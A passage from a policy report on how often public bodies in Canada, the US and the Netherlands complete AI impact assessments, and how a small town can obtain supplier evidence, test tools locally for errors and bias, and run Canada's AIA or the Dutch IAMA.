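Borthwick (2021), in *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, reported that by February 2021, the year after the directive took effect, departments had submitted only one AIA, which came from the Treasury Board, the department that wrote the directive. The defence department had used two AI-based hiring services without an AIA and explained that AI hadn't made the final hiring decisions. That was a poor reason, because the directive also covers systems that only assist a human decision-maker. A better reason may have been that the directive didn't cover internal services until the 2023 amendment.

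The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* holds at least thirteen AIAs, and the total may be much higher. The oldest of the thirteen, from October 2021, covers the vaccination check in the travel app ArriveCAN. The newest, which the Government of Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026) dates to 27 March 2026, covers a virtual assistant for pay enquiries. Five of the thirteen concern immigration and passports, including tools that sort visa applications and compare passport photos. Three concern the government's own staff, two veterans' benefits, two travel and border crossings, and one the inspection of employers who hire foreign workers.

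*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed the Canadian federal government's first AI register, which the government released in November 2025 with 409 systems from 42 departments and agencies. That total is the wrong denominator for measuring how often departments follow their own rule, so dividing thirteen by 409, which gives about 3%, does not show that they almost entirely ignore it. The right denominator is harder to work out than it seems.

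44% of the systems were still in development, and a department only has to complete the AIA before production. The register listed 39% as in production, which is about 160 systems, and thirteen is 8% of those. Departments also use 86% of the systems internally, for jobs such as summarising documents or answering staff questions. If we exclude these too, and assume that the same share applies to systems in production, about 22 systems are left and uptake rises to nearly 60%.

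That last step goes too far, because the 2023 amendment brought internal services under the directive, so an internal tool isn't automatically exempt. Many tools that only officials use still affect the public. One system in the register highlights key details for officers who review applications to hire temporary foreign workers, and another scores the risk of parcels at the border. Both may well count as internal because employees use them, yet helping an official judge an application is what the directive is about.

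Canada's uptake should be measured against the number of systems in production that help make an administrative decision. Finding that number would mean reading all 409 entries in the register, and even that might not be enough, since Das and colleagues found that about a quarter of the entries don't specify their data. There are more than 200 federal bodies, and those outside the register may use no AI or may not have reported it. Older systems also had extra time. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed risk framework for Canadian organisations, gives their deadline as 24 June 2026, seven months after the register came out. At least one AIA covers a system Canada no longer uses, the ArriveCAN vaccination check. Canada's uptake is therefore above 3%, but the public record doesn't show how far above.

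### The United States federal government

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires US federal agencies to report their AI uses every year in a public list. For deployed uses that they class as high-impact, meaning that the output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people, agencies must also state whether they have done an impact assessment and answer questions about testing, monitoring and appeals. According to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), the 2025 list had 3,611 uses, of which 445 were high-impact.

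According to *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an AI Analytics website that rebuilt the government's data file, agencies reported 37 completed impact assessments and 91 in progress for 445 high-impact uses. They gave no answer for the remaining 317. Many of those were pilots or plans for which no answer was due, so the 8% completion rate is not a reliable measure of uptake.

*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026), a study of three successive yearly lists, found that agencies had left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 deployed high-impact uses, or 44.9% of them. That puts the total at about 227, and agencies reported a finished impact assessment for at most 16% of these.

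If the 91 assessments in progress belong to deployed uses, as the reporting rules suggest, they would be another 40%, and agencies were using those systems on people before they had finished assessing them. OMB had given agencies until 3 April 2026 to comply, so this wasn't yet a breach. But an unfinished assessment can't have informed the decision to start using a system. The Department of Homeland Security, for instance, was already using an AI tool to screen job applicants' résumés when it wrote that the impact assessment would identify the tool's potential impacts.

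The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and pays benefits, was responsible for 94 of the 102 blanks. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that around the April deadline the department moved four uses out of the deployed group and filled in the required fields for the other 90. If all 90 had completed assessments, this one department would have raised the share for the whole government from 16% to about 57%. Perhaps they all did, but a filled-in field can also contain the words "in progress".

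Other agencies handled the deadline differently. The Energy Department reclassified two deployed uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact, so they no longer needed an assessment. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. Five large departments (Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation) had posted no update when FedScoop checked.

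The US lists can't show whether uptake is rising. Das and colleagues could match 1,332 uses between 2024 and 2025, but agencies had to answer the question about impact assessments in both years for only 26 of these. They answered it both times for 17 and left it blank the second time for nine. The number of blanks may have changed because a system changed, OMB reworded the question or someone missed a column.

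### Countries without counts

Many governments now publish lists of their algorithms. Helsinki launched one of the first in 2020, and Chile also has one. These lists can show how often assessments are done only if governments ask for the relevant facts, and most do not. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compares national and international lists covering 72 countries. The lists share a core of descriptive fields but rarely include information about risks, appeals or outside evaluation. A reader can learn that a tax office uses a chatbot but not whether anyone assessed it. The comparison also leaves out lists run by a single city or agency, where small bodies would be most likely to appear.

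The uptake figures above come from four rich countries, each with an established regulator or audit office. They are not reliable evidence about public bodies in poorer countries, or even about Nordic municipalities, whose legal duties resemble the Dutch ones but whose capacity may differ.

### Does size explain uptake?

Small bodies may do fewer of the assessments they are required to do because they have less time and expertise, but the datasets described so far can't properly test this. The ICO surveyed councils of many sizes but didn't publish the answers by size. The Court of Audit and the Canadian government covered only national bodies, and Bits of Freedom picked only large cities.

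The closest figures come from the United States, where Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) groups agencies by number of employees. In 2025, large agencies (more than 15,000 employees) reported an average of 211 AI uses, midsize agencies 48, and small agencies (fewer than 1,000 employees) five. Brookings doesn't break down the assessments by agency size, and doing so probably wouldn't help much, because the eleven small agencies reported only 60 uses in total. If the usual 12% of these were high-impact, there would be about seven, which is too few for a meaningful percentage.

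Many smaller agencies say they have no high-impact uses. An earlier FedScoop article on agencies' compliance plans lists the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the Export-Import Bank and the Federal Housing Finance Agency among them. If they are right, they are not required to do assessments, so their uptake rate is undefined rather than zero. The same may be true of many small municipalities that use AI only to transcribe meetings.

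Being large does not ensure that a public body completes its assessments. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reports that the FBI had not completed the impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which has hundreds of thousands of employees, had left its fields blank.

Bodies of the same size can also behave very differently. Groningen and Tilburg both have between 200,000 and 250,000 inhabitants, but Groningen sent its documents within weeks and Tilburg had none to send. Nijmegen and Breda both have just under 200,000. Nijmegen was the only one of the ten cities to deliver its documents within the legal time limit, while Breda had sent nothing after half a year. Two pairs of cities are weak evidence, and Breda may have assessments that it didn't send. But if staff numbers were the deciding factor, we'd expect such pairs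 to look more alike.

Routine may explain more of the difference. Groningen had already set up an independent committee to advise its executive on data and technology, and Utrecht had developed its own ethical assessment with university researchers. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* notes that nearly half of Canada's published AIAs concern the immigration department. A department that has done several assessments has a template, a few people who know the process and a manager who expects the document. Such a department also has more systems that need assessing, so we can't tell how much of the concentration comes from routine.

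Small bodies are badly placed to develop this kind of routine. A town that buys one high-risk system every two years has to learn the process again each time, possibly with a different official. Bits of Freedom's 2022 study found that almost all of the ten largest Dutch municipalities already had capacity problems, and as a result dealt with privacy questions late or not at all. Towns with a tenth of the staff are unlikely to do better, so uptake is probably lower in small bodies, but this is an inference from the problems of large ones. In a small town, though, two or three officials may know every program it uses, which could make a missing assessment easier to notice.

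When bodies are small, the rate of assessment depends heavily on whether one counts systems or bodies. Suppose a city has assessed 30 of its 40 high-risk systems, and 20 nearby towns have two such systems each and have assessed none. Then 30 of 80 systems have been assessed, or 38%, but only one of 21 bodies has done an assessment, or 5%. The second figure is more relevant to residents of the towns. The ICO counted bodies and the Court of Audit counted systems, so the difference between their percentages can't be read as a trend.

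### Errors in both halves of the fraction

Counts of completed assessments can be too high, because officials who report on their own organisation have a reason to be generous and almost nobody checks. The counts can also be too low, because the GDPR doesn't require a body to publish its DPIAs. Without Bagchi's requests, much of the paperwork from Amsterdam and Groningen might not have become public. Bits of Freedom wants municipalities to publish their assessments without being asked, and rejects the argument that this would reveal sensitive information. Publication would also reduce the work of answering requests, which is a real burden for a small office.

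Errors in the number of systems that need an assessment are harder to notice. When GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, checked the AI lists of 20 federal agencies in 2023, it found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of them. Two agencies had listed uses that they later decided weren't AI. When a body underrates a system's risk at screening, the system no longer counts as needing an assessment, so the share of required assessments the body has completed goes up. The Energy Department reduced its number of unassessed high-impact uses in this way without assessing anything.

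The effect can be large. In the earlier screening example, the town rated 20 of its 150 programs as needing a full assessment and wrongly gave 13 others a low rating. If it has completed 14 assessments, it can report an uptake of 70%, but the true figure is 42%, because 33 programs needed one. The law requires the town to finish each assessment before it starts using the program. If it did so for only nine of the 14, the figure falls to 27%. An outsider who sees only the 70% can't work out either of the lower figures.

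The town could avoid most of the problem by publishing the counts themselves: 150 programs listed, 20 rated as needing an assessment, 14 assessed and nine assessed in time. The inventory already contains these figures if it records the dates of assessment and first use. If the town also published the result of the yearly sample check, a councillor could see that some of the 130 low ratings were probably wrong. If a few hundred small municipalities did the same, someone could finally calculate their uptake.

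## Getting evidence about the system: supplier documents and local tests

Once the town knows which programs need an assessment, it has to find out how they work and how often they go wrong. Small public bodies usually buy their AI, so the supplier holds most of that information. The town can ask the supplier for it, test the programs itself, or both. If it does neither, it can only base its assessment on the supplier's marketing.

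Larger bodies depend on their suppliers too. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees who deal with technology or purchasing in seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. Five of the cities couldn't develop AI themselves.

### The facts to ask for and the clauses that secure them

The table lists what the town needs to know about the debt tool, a contract clause that would secure each fact, and what the EU's AI Act will require the supplier to provide if the tool counts as high-risk.

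| Fact | What the town needs to know | Contract clause | Supplier's duty under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | Whether the supplier designed the tool to prompt offers of help, and where it works badly | The supplier uses the town's data only on the town's written instructions | State the intended purpose and the foreseeable circumstances that create risk |
| Training data | Which households, from which places and years, and what counted as "serious debt" | The supplier guarantees the source of its data and models and hands over documentation | Give relevant information about the data, when appropriate |
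| Error rates | False alarms and missed households, in total and by group, with the number of cases tested | A minimum accuracy, and a right to test and audit | State the accuracy and how the supplier measured it, and the results for specific groups when appropriate |
| Changes after updates | When the supplier will change the tool and how the error rates will move | Notice before each change, a new test, and a right to leave if the tool gets worse | Describe changes that the supplier planned when it first certified the system |

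The definition of "serious debt" is easy to overlook. If the supplier trained the tool on households that had registered for debt counselling, the tool would predict who asks for help. It could miss people who are too ashamed to ask, and those are the people the town most wants to reach.

Error rates are only useful if somebody can interpret them. A privacy manager in a large city told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked suppliers for figures such as R-squared, a measure of how well a model fits its data, without knowing which values were good enough. It's better to ask for numbers of people, which an official with no statistical training can judge. The town could ask, "Out of 1,000 households like ours, how many would the tool flag, and how many of those would have serious debts?" For the invented tool, the answers are 135 and 40, and the tool misses another ten households with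 serious debts.

The ICO's *Contracts and third parties*, part of the UK regulator's audit toolkit, advises organisations to decide what accuracy they will accept before they buy, write accuracy targets into the contract, agree when to re-evaluate and retrain the model, keep the right to audit, and avoid buying a system whose bias nobody can reduce. Deciding on accuracy first matters because a town that sets its limit after seeing the supplier's figure will probably find that figure acceptable. The ICO wrote the page for senior managers and compliance staff, but warns that they may need a technical specialist to explain parts of it, and our town doesn't have one.

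When a supplier handles personal data on a public body's behalf, data protection law requires their contract to oblige the supplier to help with the body's DPIA. But "help" is vague, and a supplier could meet the obligation by sending a brochure. The town can list the four facts from the table in an annex to the contract and state that helping means providing them.

Towns don't have to write the other clauses from scratch either. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments formed in 2023, publishes a Vendor Agreement that a public body can attach to its own contract. It requires the supplier to have a plan for AI incidents, fix any that occur, and give the buyer a way to monitor and audit performance. Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues interviewed preferred to pick out the items they cared about most. But deciding what to leave out takes expertise, so a town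 without a specialist may do better to attach the whole agreement and let the supplier object.

Some employees regretted the contracts they had signed once a system began to cause harm, but by then it was usually too late because cities often didn't renegotiate. One city that couldn't reach its supplier discovered that its contract allowed at most five support calls. So the town should also specify in the contract what happens if the supplier misses a target. It couldn't enforce a clause like "The supplier will aim for high accuracy", but it could enforce one like "The town may leave without charge if more than half of the flagged households have no serious debt".

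### What the AI Act will oblige suppliers to provide

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to provide instructions for use. According to the European Commission's online edition, *Article 13*, these must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", be understandable to the organisation that uses the system, and cover the system's intended purpose and level of accuracy. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* also lists foreseeable risks, performance statistics for specific groups of people, and the measures that let staff oversee the system. These instructions would answer many of the town's questions, and the supplier would be legally required to provide them even if the town forgot to ask.

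The supplier's duties for the listed uses start on 2 December 2027, the same day as the FRIA duty, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary of the amended Act by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The exemption for systems already on the market also applies to these duties, so the supplier of an established product may not have to provide instructions until 2030. Until then, the town has to get the facts for its DPIA through the contract.

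The duty also doesn't apply if the supplier argues successfully that the debt tool isn't high-risk. Even when it does apply, the accuracy figures come from the supplier's own tests, perhaps on households in a big city where most people rent. The town would then know only how the tool performed there, which is a reason to test it locally as well.

### What suppliers disclose when public bodies ask

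The best evidence on what suppliers disclose when the law doesn't require it comes from another GovAI document, the AI FactSheet, a standard form with 23 open questions about a system's design, training data, performance and safeguards. More than 300 public bodies use it. The coalition keeps a searchable registry of completed forms, and a supplier normally has to complete one to join. The coalition mainly checks that the form is complete and leaves each government to judge the answers, so a listing doesn't mean the coalition has approved the system.

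In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 forms that suppliers had completed by October 2025. Two researchers with expertise in evaluating AI separately scored the answers on a published scale from one to three, then settled their disagreements. The team also interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies.

Suppliers were best at explaining what their products are for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score for this. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score, often because the answer would have fitted almost any product. One supplier wrote that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images" and gave no further details. Ten forms got the middle score, for example because they named the type of data but not the places it came from.

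The answers on performance were worse. In 21 forms the supplier reported no results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy. The remaining 18 forms gave some figure, but none described the testing well enough for the top score. One supplier reported 90% accuracy in internal testing without explaining what the test was. No supplier had used a public dataset, so a buyer couldn't compare two products. Another supplier answered the performance question with the time its product saves on writing reports, which is useful for budgeting but not for assessing risk.

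A better form would not remove many of the reasons suppliers gave for withholding information. Anything they write to a US public body may become public under freedom of information laws, and competitors could then read it. Small firms worried about this most, because they have few lawyers to advise them. Some suppliers also didn't know the answers, because they had built their products on another company's large model and that company hadn't told them what data it used.

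Not all the buyers wanted technical answers, either. A finance specialist in the smallest city in the sample, with a population in the 20,000s or a little above, didn't care how a product worked and only wanted to know how it solved the city's problem. That's a sensible question, but the answer depends on error rates, because the debt tool solves the town's problem only if the phone calls reach people in debt.

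Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form works better as the start of a conversation than as an assessment. They advise the coalition not to certify products based on the forms alone, and they advise governments to add trials, testing and independent audits. They think even a poor answer is useful if the buyer follows it up. For example, one supplier wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review. An official could ask who does the reviewing, how many cases they see in a day, and how often they overrule the system. The assessment should note any of these figures that the supplier has never collected.

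The evidence that the forms fail as assessments is strong, since anyone with the 39 documents could repeat the count. The suppliers had also volunteered, so those that didn't may well disclose less. The evidence that the forms start useful conversations is weaker. It comes from interviews in a project that the researchers carried out with the coalition's leadership, and they didn't track purchases to see whether follow-up questions produced the missing numbers. A conversation also needs someone on the town's side with time to hold it and a supplier who cares about the answer.

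### Bargaining with a supplier

Whether the supplier cares depends largely on whether the town can walk away from the deal. Johnson and colleagues heard of some open suppliers. One explained where its drones' software was inaccurate, and the city changed its rules to keep the drones out of those places. But they heard of many more suppliers that withheld basic facts, often claiming they were intellectual property. City employees had asked how accurate a system was for different demographic groups, and whether the supplier would train its models on the city's data, but could not get answers.

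A supplier told an IT director in a medium-sized city that basic performance information was proprietary. The director refused the purchase because a council-approved policy required an AI review and didn't accept that answer. In other cities, reviewers could raise the same objection but couldn't block purchases, and many went ahead. A town of 20,000 can make this information a condition of buying as easily as a large city can, and the rule takes no staff time until a supplier refuses.

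The rule works only if there's a negotiation. In most of the purchases Johnson and colleagues heard about, the city had skipped the formal competition in which it would normally put questions to suppliers. Staff bought cheap subscriptions with a purchasing card, accepted free tools and donations, or joined a contract that another government had negotiated. Small bodies probably do this even more, since more of their purchases fall below the price at which the formal rules start. Joining another government's contract saves a lot of work, but the town gets whatever terms that government agreed to, so somebody should check the contract for the four facts first.

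Public bodies have even less room to act when AI features arrive in software they already use. Several cities struggled to switch off new AI functions in office software that they couldn't do without. One city stopped paying for the video-call service Zoom because its staff were uncomfortable with the AI note-taker. Towns can drop a product they can replace, but they can hardly drop the system that pays out benefits.

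The interviews took place between December 2023 and June 2024, and the GovAI Coalition launched publicly in March 2024, so suppliers may now be more used to such questions. The researchers didn't interview suppliers. Their sample also leaned towards large cities, and they counted places with up to 200,000 residents as "small". A town of 20,000 presumably has less bargaining power than the people they interviewed.

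Regulators could do some of this work for small buyers. In January 2026 two British ministers asked the ICO for a plan to enable safe AI innovation, and ICO (2026) replied in May with plans that included a code of practice on AI. Carey reports in *ICO sets out plans for statutory AI code of practice* that the regulator also promised a "transparency resource" to help small firms and public bodies make data protection checks when they buy ready-made cloud AI tools. The letter to ministers, quoted by Lepper (2026) in *Information watchdog to publish guidance for councils on procuring AI*, gave no publication date, and the resource doesn't appear to have come out yet.

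The value of a list of questions for suppliers depends on whether suppliers answer them. The Local Government Association's *Responsibly buying AI* gives English councils such questions, grouped by the job of each person involved in a purchase, to help councils comply with equality and data protection law. In a small council, one person may have to work through several of these lists and then send the questions to a supplier that can ignore them. If the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a list of the facts it expects every supplier of AI tools to provide, a small council could point to the regulator's list, and a supplier could prepare one answer for all its customers.

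### Testing the tool locally

Whatever the supplier provides, a town can learn some things only by trying the tool on its own residents. There is little evidence on how often public bodies do this. Four of the employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed had evaluated systems themselves, and all four worked in cities of more than 500,000 people. One city bought a gunshot detection system whose supplier provided no performance evaluations or advice on how to assess it, so the staff created their own measures. Seven other employees thought monitoring performance was the supplier's job. Amsterdam has tested one of its own algorithms for bias, but it has specialists that a town lacks.

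The town has to run a trial before it signs a contract, or at least before it loses the right to leave. Johnson and colleagues found that cities often had to sign a contract before they could use a system. The town can ask for a paid trial month with no obligation to continue. It must also do a short DPIA for the trial, even if it plans to score the households only once.

During the trial month, the town's normal debt service keeps helping anyone who asks. The tool scores all 9,000 households and flags 1,215. That is too many to phone for a test, so a social worker phones 100 of these, drawn at random, offers help as usual and notes whether each household has serious debts. At 20 minutes a call, this takes about 33 hours, which is a lot for a small team but possible once.

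With the invented tool, about 70 of the 100 households would have no serious debt. The sample is chosen by chance, so the true share among all 1,215 could be somewhat different. The 95% interval runs from about 61% to 79%. (If the town repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true share.) The town had decided not to sign if more than half of the flagged households had no serious debt. The whole interval is above half, so 100 calls are enough for that decision. With 20 calls, the interval would run from about 50% to 90%, and the supplier could fairly reply that the result was due to chance.

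The social worker should also check whether the debt service already knew the 30 or so households that did have serious debts. If 25 of them were already getting help, the tool found five new households for 33 hours of work, and a letter to every address might have done better. The ICO also recommends comparing a new system with the existing one, and small bodies are well placed to do this because they can observe the old process directly.

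Households that the tool misses are harder to find, because nobody phones the ones it didn't flag. In the invented example, 90 of the 7,785 households that the tool doesn't flag should have been flagged. If the town phoned 100 of the 7,785 at random, it would have about a one in three chance of finding none of the 90. It's more efficient to start with people known to have been in trouble. Suppose 40 households came to the town for help with serious debts last year. The supplier can run the tool on the records from just before they came, and the town can count how many it would have flagged. If it would have flagged 32, the tool finds somewhere between two-thirds and nine-tenths of households like these. This test takes an afternoon, but the result may not apply to households that never ask for help.

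### Why a small town can't measure bias alone

The trial can show how often the tool is wrong overall, but it probably can't show whether the tool is wrong more often for some groups than for others. In another invented example, the town also wants to buy a tool that flags income support applications for extra checks. The town tests the tool on last year's applications and looks at the 250 people who were eligible, none of whom the tool should have flagged. Of these, 200 were born in the country and 50 abroad.

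| | Eligible applicants | Wrongly flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in the country | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Born abroad | 50 | 10 | 20% |

The tool wrongly flagged 20% of people born abroad and 10% of others, but the gap comes from only five people. If it had wrongly flagged five people born abroad instead of ten, the two rates would have been equal. Five extra cases could easily occur by chance in one year and not in the next.

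To put a number on this, the town first works out the standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance from one such test to another. For two groups it is the square root of the sum of each group's rate × (1 − rate) ÷ size:

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 200 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 50) ≈ 0.060, or 6 percentage points.

The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is 10 ± 12 points, or about −2 to 22. The town therefore can't tell the gap from chance. The results are consistent with anything from a slight bias in favour of people born abroad to a tool that wrongly flags them three times as often as other applicants.

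Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 50 people in the smaller group. Even if the town could test a million more applicants born in the country, the interval would still run from about −1 to 21. This is a problem because the people most at risk of unfair treatment are often few, and a small town has even fewer of them. The town may also not know who they are, since it probably records age and place of birth but not disability.

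Even if the true gap is exactly 10 points, a test of this size has only about a 38% chance of producing an interval that excludes zero, so the town would probably miss the bias. For an 80% chance, it would need about three times as many people in each group, or roughly three years of applications. By then the supplier would probably have changed the tool.

Ten such towns could get much stronger evidence by pooling their results. If each had the same numbers, together they would have 200 wrong flags among 2,000 people born in the country and 100 among 500 born abroad. The gap would still be 10 points, but the interval would run from about 6 to 14, which chance can't easily explain. The towns would have to use the same version of the tool with the same settings, and someone would have to organise the pooling. The supplier may be best placed to do this because it already deals with all ten towns,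 so the contract could require it to combine the results and share them.

How a town records its test results matters a lot. An official who knows a little statistics might write "we found no significant difference between groups", which is correct but badly misleading. Councillors will take it to mean that the tool treats the groups equally, although the same test couldn't rule out a gap of 20 percentage points. It's better to write: "The tool wrongly flagged 20 of 200 eligible applicants born in the country and 10 of 50 born abroad. We tested too few people to know whether this difference is real." This takes no more effort, and another town can add the numbers to its own.

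### Checks that work with small numbers

Some useful checks don't need large numbers, because they look for causes instead of rates. The town has ten files of eligible people born abroad whom the tool wrongly flagged, and an official can read them all in a morning. Suppose six of these applicants had worked in another country, and the tool treated their missing national income records as a sign of hidden income. The town would then know one way the tool fails, even though the gap between the groups was too uncertain to prove anything. It could ask the supplier to fix the fault or tell staff to ignore such flags. The official should also read some of the other 20 files, since the same fault may have affected people born in the country who worked abroad.

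An official who reads files expecting a problem with foreign income may see one where the real cause was a typing error. To guard against this, a colleague can read the same files without knowing what the official found, and the two can then compare notes. Any explanation they agree on should also be testable. If foreign income is the cause, changing only that field in a test application should remove the flag, and the supplier can try this in a few minutes.

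Front-line staff can often name likely failures before anyone runs the tool. The people who answer the debt line know that some tenants pay a private landlord in cash and that students often share one energy contract. The town should ask them early, with a specific question such as "Whose records make their situation look better or worse than it is?" It can then check whether the tool gets those households wrong. After the trial, it can ask staff when they disagreed with a score and why. Their answers may be biased, since some may fear for their jobs and others may welcome anything that shortens the queue, so the town should check each answer against the files.

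Chatbots and tools that write summaries need a different kind of test, because they don't flag anyone. The town can write 30 questions to which staff know the answers, including a few that are clumsily worded or contain a wrong assumption, and read every reply. One of the cities in the study by Johnson and colleagues bought a chatbot service without considering that it might invent answers, a risk that such a test might have exposed. Even if all 30 replies are correct, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%, because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of questions. With 300 questions the limit would be about 1%, but a small team can't read that many replies often.

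It helps to keep these tests so that the town can rerun the same 30 questions after each update, along with the 40 debt households if it may lawfully keep their records for this purpose. If the tool used to find 32 of the 40 households and now finds 21, the town can see that something has changed without waiting for the supplier to announce it.

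## Completing the assessment: scored questionnaires, group discussion and templates

Once the town has the supplier's documents and its own test results, someone has to turn them into an assessment. The format affects which problems the assessors notice and how many assessors the town needs. Canada's AIA is a scored questionnaire, while the Dutch IAMA guides a group discussion. Our town could use either one, since the Canadian government publishes its questionnaire under an open licence and the Dutch government has put the IAMA on its website.

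### How Canada scores a system

The Government of Canada's official page for the questionnaire, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, lists 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning what the department does to reduce the risk. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points, including 55 for questions about the data and 52 for questions about the effects on people. The other 62 cover the project, the system, the algorithm and the decision.

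The impact level depends on the risk points as a percentage of 169. Level I covers scores up to 25%, level II up to 50%, level III up to 75%, and level IV anything higher.

A department can deduct 15% from its risk score only if it gets at least 62 of the 77 points (80%) available for the mitigation questions. Suppose a federal department assessed something like the debt tool and got 93 risk points, or 55%, which is level III. With 62 mitigation points, the risk score would fall to about 79 points, or 47%, which is level II, but with 61 the tool would stay at level III.

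The deduction lowers the level only of systems that score just above a boundary. A system drops from level IV to level III if its raw score is between 76% and about 88%, from level III to level II if it is between 51% and about 59%, and from level II to level I if it is between 26% and about 29%.

The table shows what each level requires, based on the Government of Canada's November 2024 proposal, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*, and the final wording may differ in places.

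| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review by outside experts | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Who makes the final decision | The system may | The system may | A person | A person |
| Explanation for the people affected | General, on a website | Also an individual one after a refusal | As at level II | As at level II |
| Who approves the system | The senior official in charge of the programme | The same official | The head of the department | The Treasury Board |

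In the example, the 62nd mitigation point means that a person no longer has to make each final decision and that a less senior official can approve the system. There's a case for relaxing the rules when a department controls its system well, but the department answers the mitigation questions itself, and in the design phase many of them are about intentions. In the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), the questions change from "Will you" to "Have you" when the project moves to implementation. An early result can therefore rest partly on promises. The department has to complete the AIA again before launch and publish that version, which should catch any promises it didn't keep.

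No score leads to a refusal. A level IV system needs the Treasury Board's approval, and with that approval the department can use it.

The worst feature for a low-capacity body is the rule that officials who don't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious on mitigation questions, where it makes the deduction harder to get, but on risk questions it makes the system look safer. The department in the example would need to lose only nine of its 93 risk points to reach level II, and it could lose them because the supplier wouldn't say where its data came from. Giving unknown answers the highest score would put harmless tools with poor documentation at level III or IV, but it would also give officials a reason to press the supplier. A few questions, such as whether the training data contain biases, have an "unsure" option with a box for the reason,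 so a reader can see that the answer is missing.

One official can complete the form alone, although the Canadian government recommends a team with expertise in the service, the data and the system's design, and requires departments to consult their lawyers. OECD OPSI's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2019), an entry in a catalogue of tools for governments, gives a minimum of 35 minutes for an older version with about 60 questions. The current form has 106 questions, many of which need a written explanation. If each takes five minutes, which is a guess, the form would take nearly nine hours. Federal officials can also ask a central team for help completing it, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, but our town has no such team.

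### How the IAMA discussion works

The IAMA produces written advice instead of a score. Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026), in *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*, recommend that four to seven people meet in person, led by a chair. The group needs at least the project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer. The discussion has five parts, and for the debt tool they would go roughly like this:

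- **Why.** The group describes the problem, the goal, the legal basis and who is responsible for what. It also plans how the town could stop using the tool. If the AI Act prohibits the system, the town can't use it.
- **What.** The group discusses the type of algorithm, the alternatives, the data and the accuracy. One question is when the quality is good enough. The town has already answered it with its limit of half the flagged households.
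- **How.** The group describes what the social worker does with a score, whether she can ignore it, and how residents can report a problem. It also considers whether another department might use the scores for something else, such as looking for fraud.
- **Human rights.** The group brainstorms about the rights the tool could affect and then keeps the ones it could realistically affect. The lawyer checks these against specific laws and court rulings.
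- **Closing.** The group weighs the interests on both sides and writes advice on whether to use the tool and on what conditions. The responsible official or politician then decides, and has to accept or reject any remaining risks explicitly.

If the laws and rulings don't settle whether an effect on someone's rights is justified, the group takes three more steps. It rates the effect as light, medium or serious, judges whether the tool is likely to achieve its goal, and looks for a less harmful way to achieve it. At two points, the group must stop and rethink the plan if using the tool would be unreasonable. The IAMA can therefore end in advice to drop the tool, which the AIA can't.

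Group discussion also handles missing facts better than a scored questionnaire. The separate guidance, *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), advises the group to turn each question it can't answer into an action point and name the person who will follow it up. If the supplier won't disclose its data sources, for example, the town records a follow-up task instead of a lower score.

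The IAMA is weaker on independent review. The chair should have no stake in the system, but nobody outside the group has to examine the assessment, whereas Canadian departments need an outside expert to review theirs from level II upwards. A neutral chair may also be hard to find in a town hall where everyone has worked with the head of welfare for years.

### What changed in February 2026

Utrecht University developed the IAMA for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021 and revised it in February 2026. According to Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026), the new version is simpler and draws on user feedback. The explanations have moved into the separate guidance, and icons mark the questions that correspond to the FRIA duty, so a municipality can use the IAMA to prepare its FRIA. Organisations that completed the 2021 version don't have to redo the assessment.

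The simplification removed at least one question that small bodies needed. The 2021 form had a question about whether enough qualified staff were available, now and in the future, to manage and adjust the algorithm. The 2026 form instead has a question about whether the staff involved know enough about AI and what training they need. A town with one well-trained official and nobody to replace her could answer the new question favourably.

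The new form's instructions also name subsection 4.6 as one of the most important in the human rights part, but that part ends at 4.5. A first-time user may spend a while looking for the missing subsection, though an experienced chair will ignore the error.

Gerards and colleagues also deal with general assistants such as Copilot. These tools have no single goal, so a group can't judge whether they achieve it. They recommend that the group choose specific uses and assess those. For Lewisham's staff this might mean one discussion about summarising consultation responses and another about drafting letters to tenants. The group should also discuss how to keep staff from using the tool for other things.

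### The people the IAMA needs

The form suggests two sessions of two hours and one of one hour. The guidance suggests about six hours in two or three sessions, ideally with a week or two between them. Four people meeting for five hours use 20 hours of staff time, and seven people meeting for six hours use 42. These totals exclude preparation and the lawyer's research.

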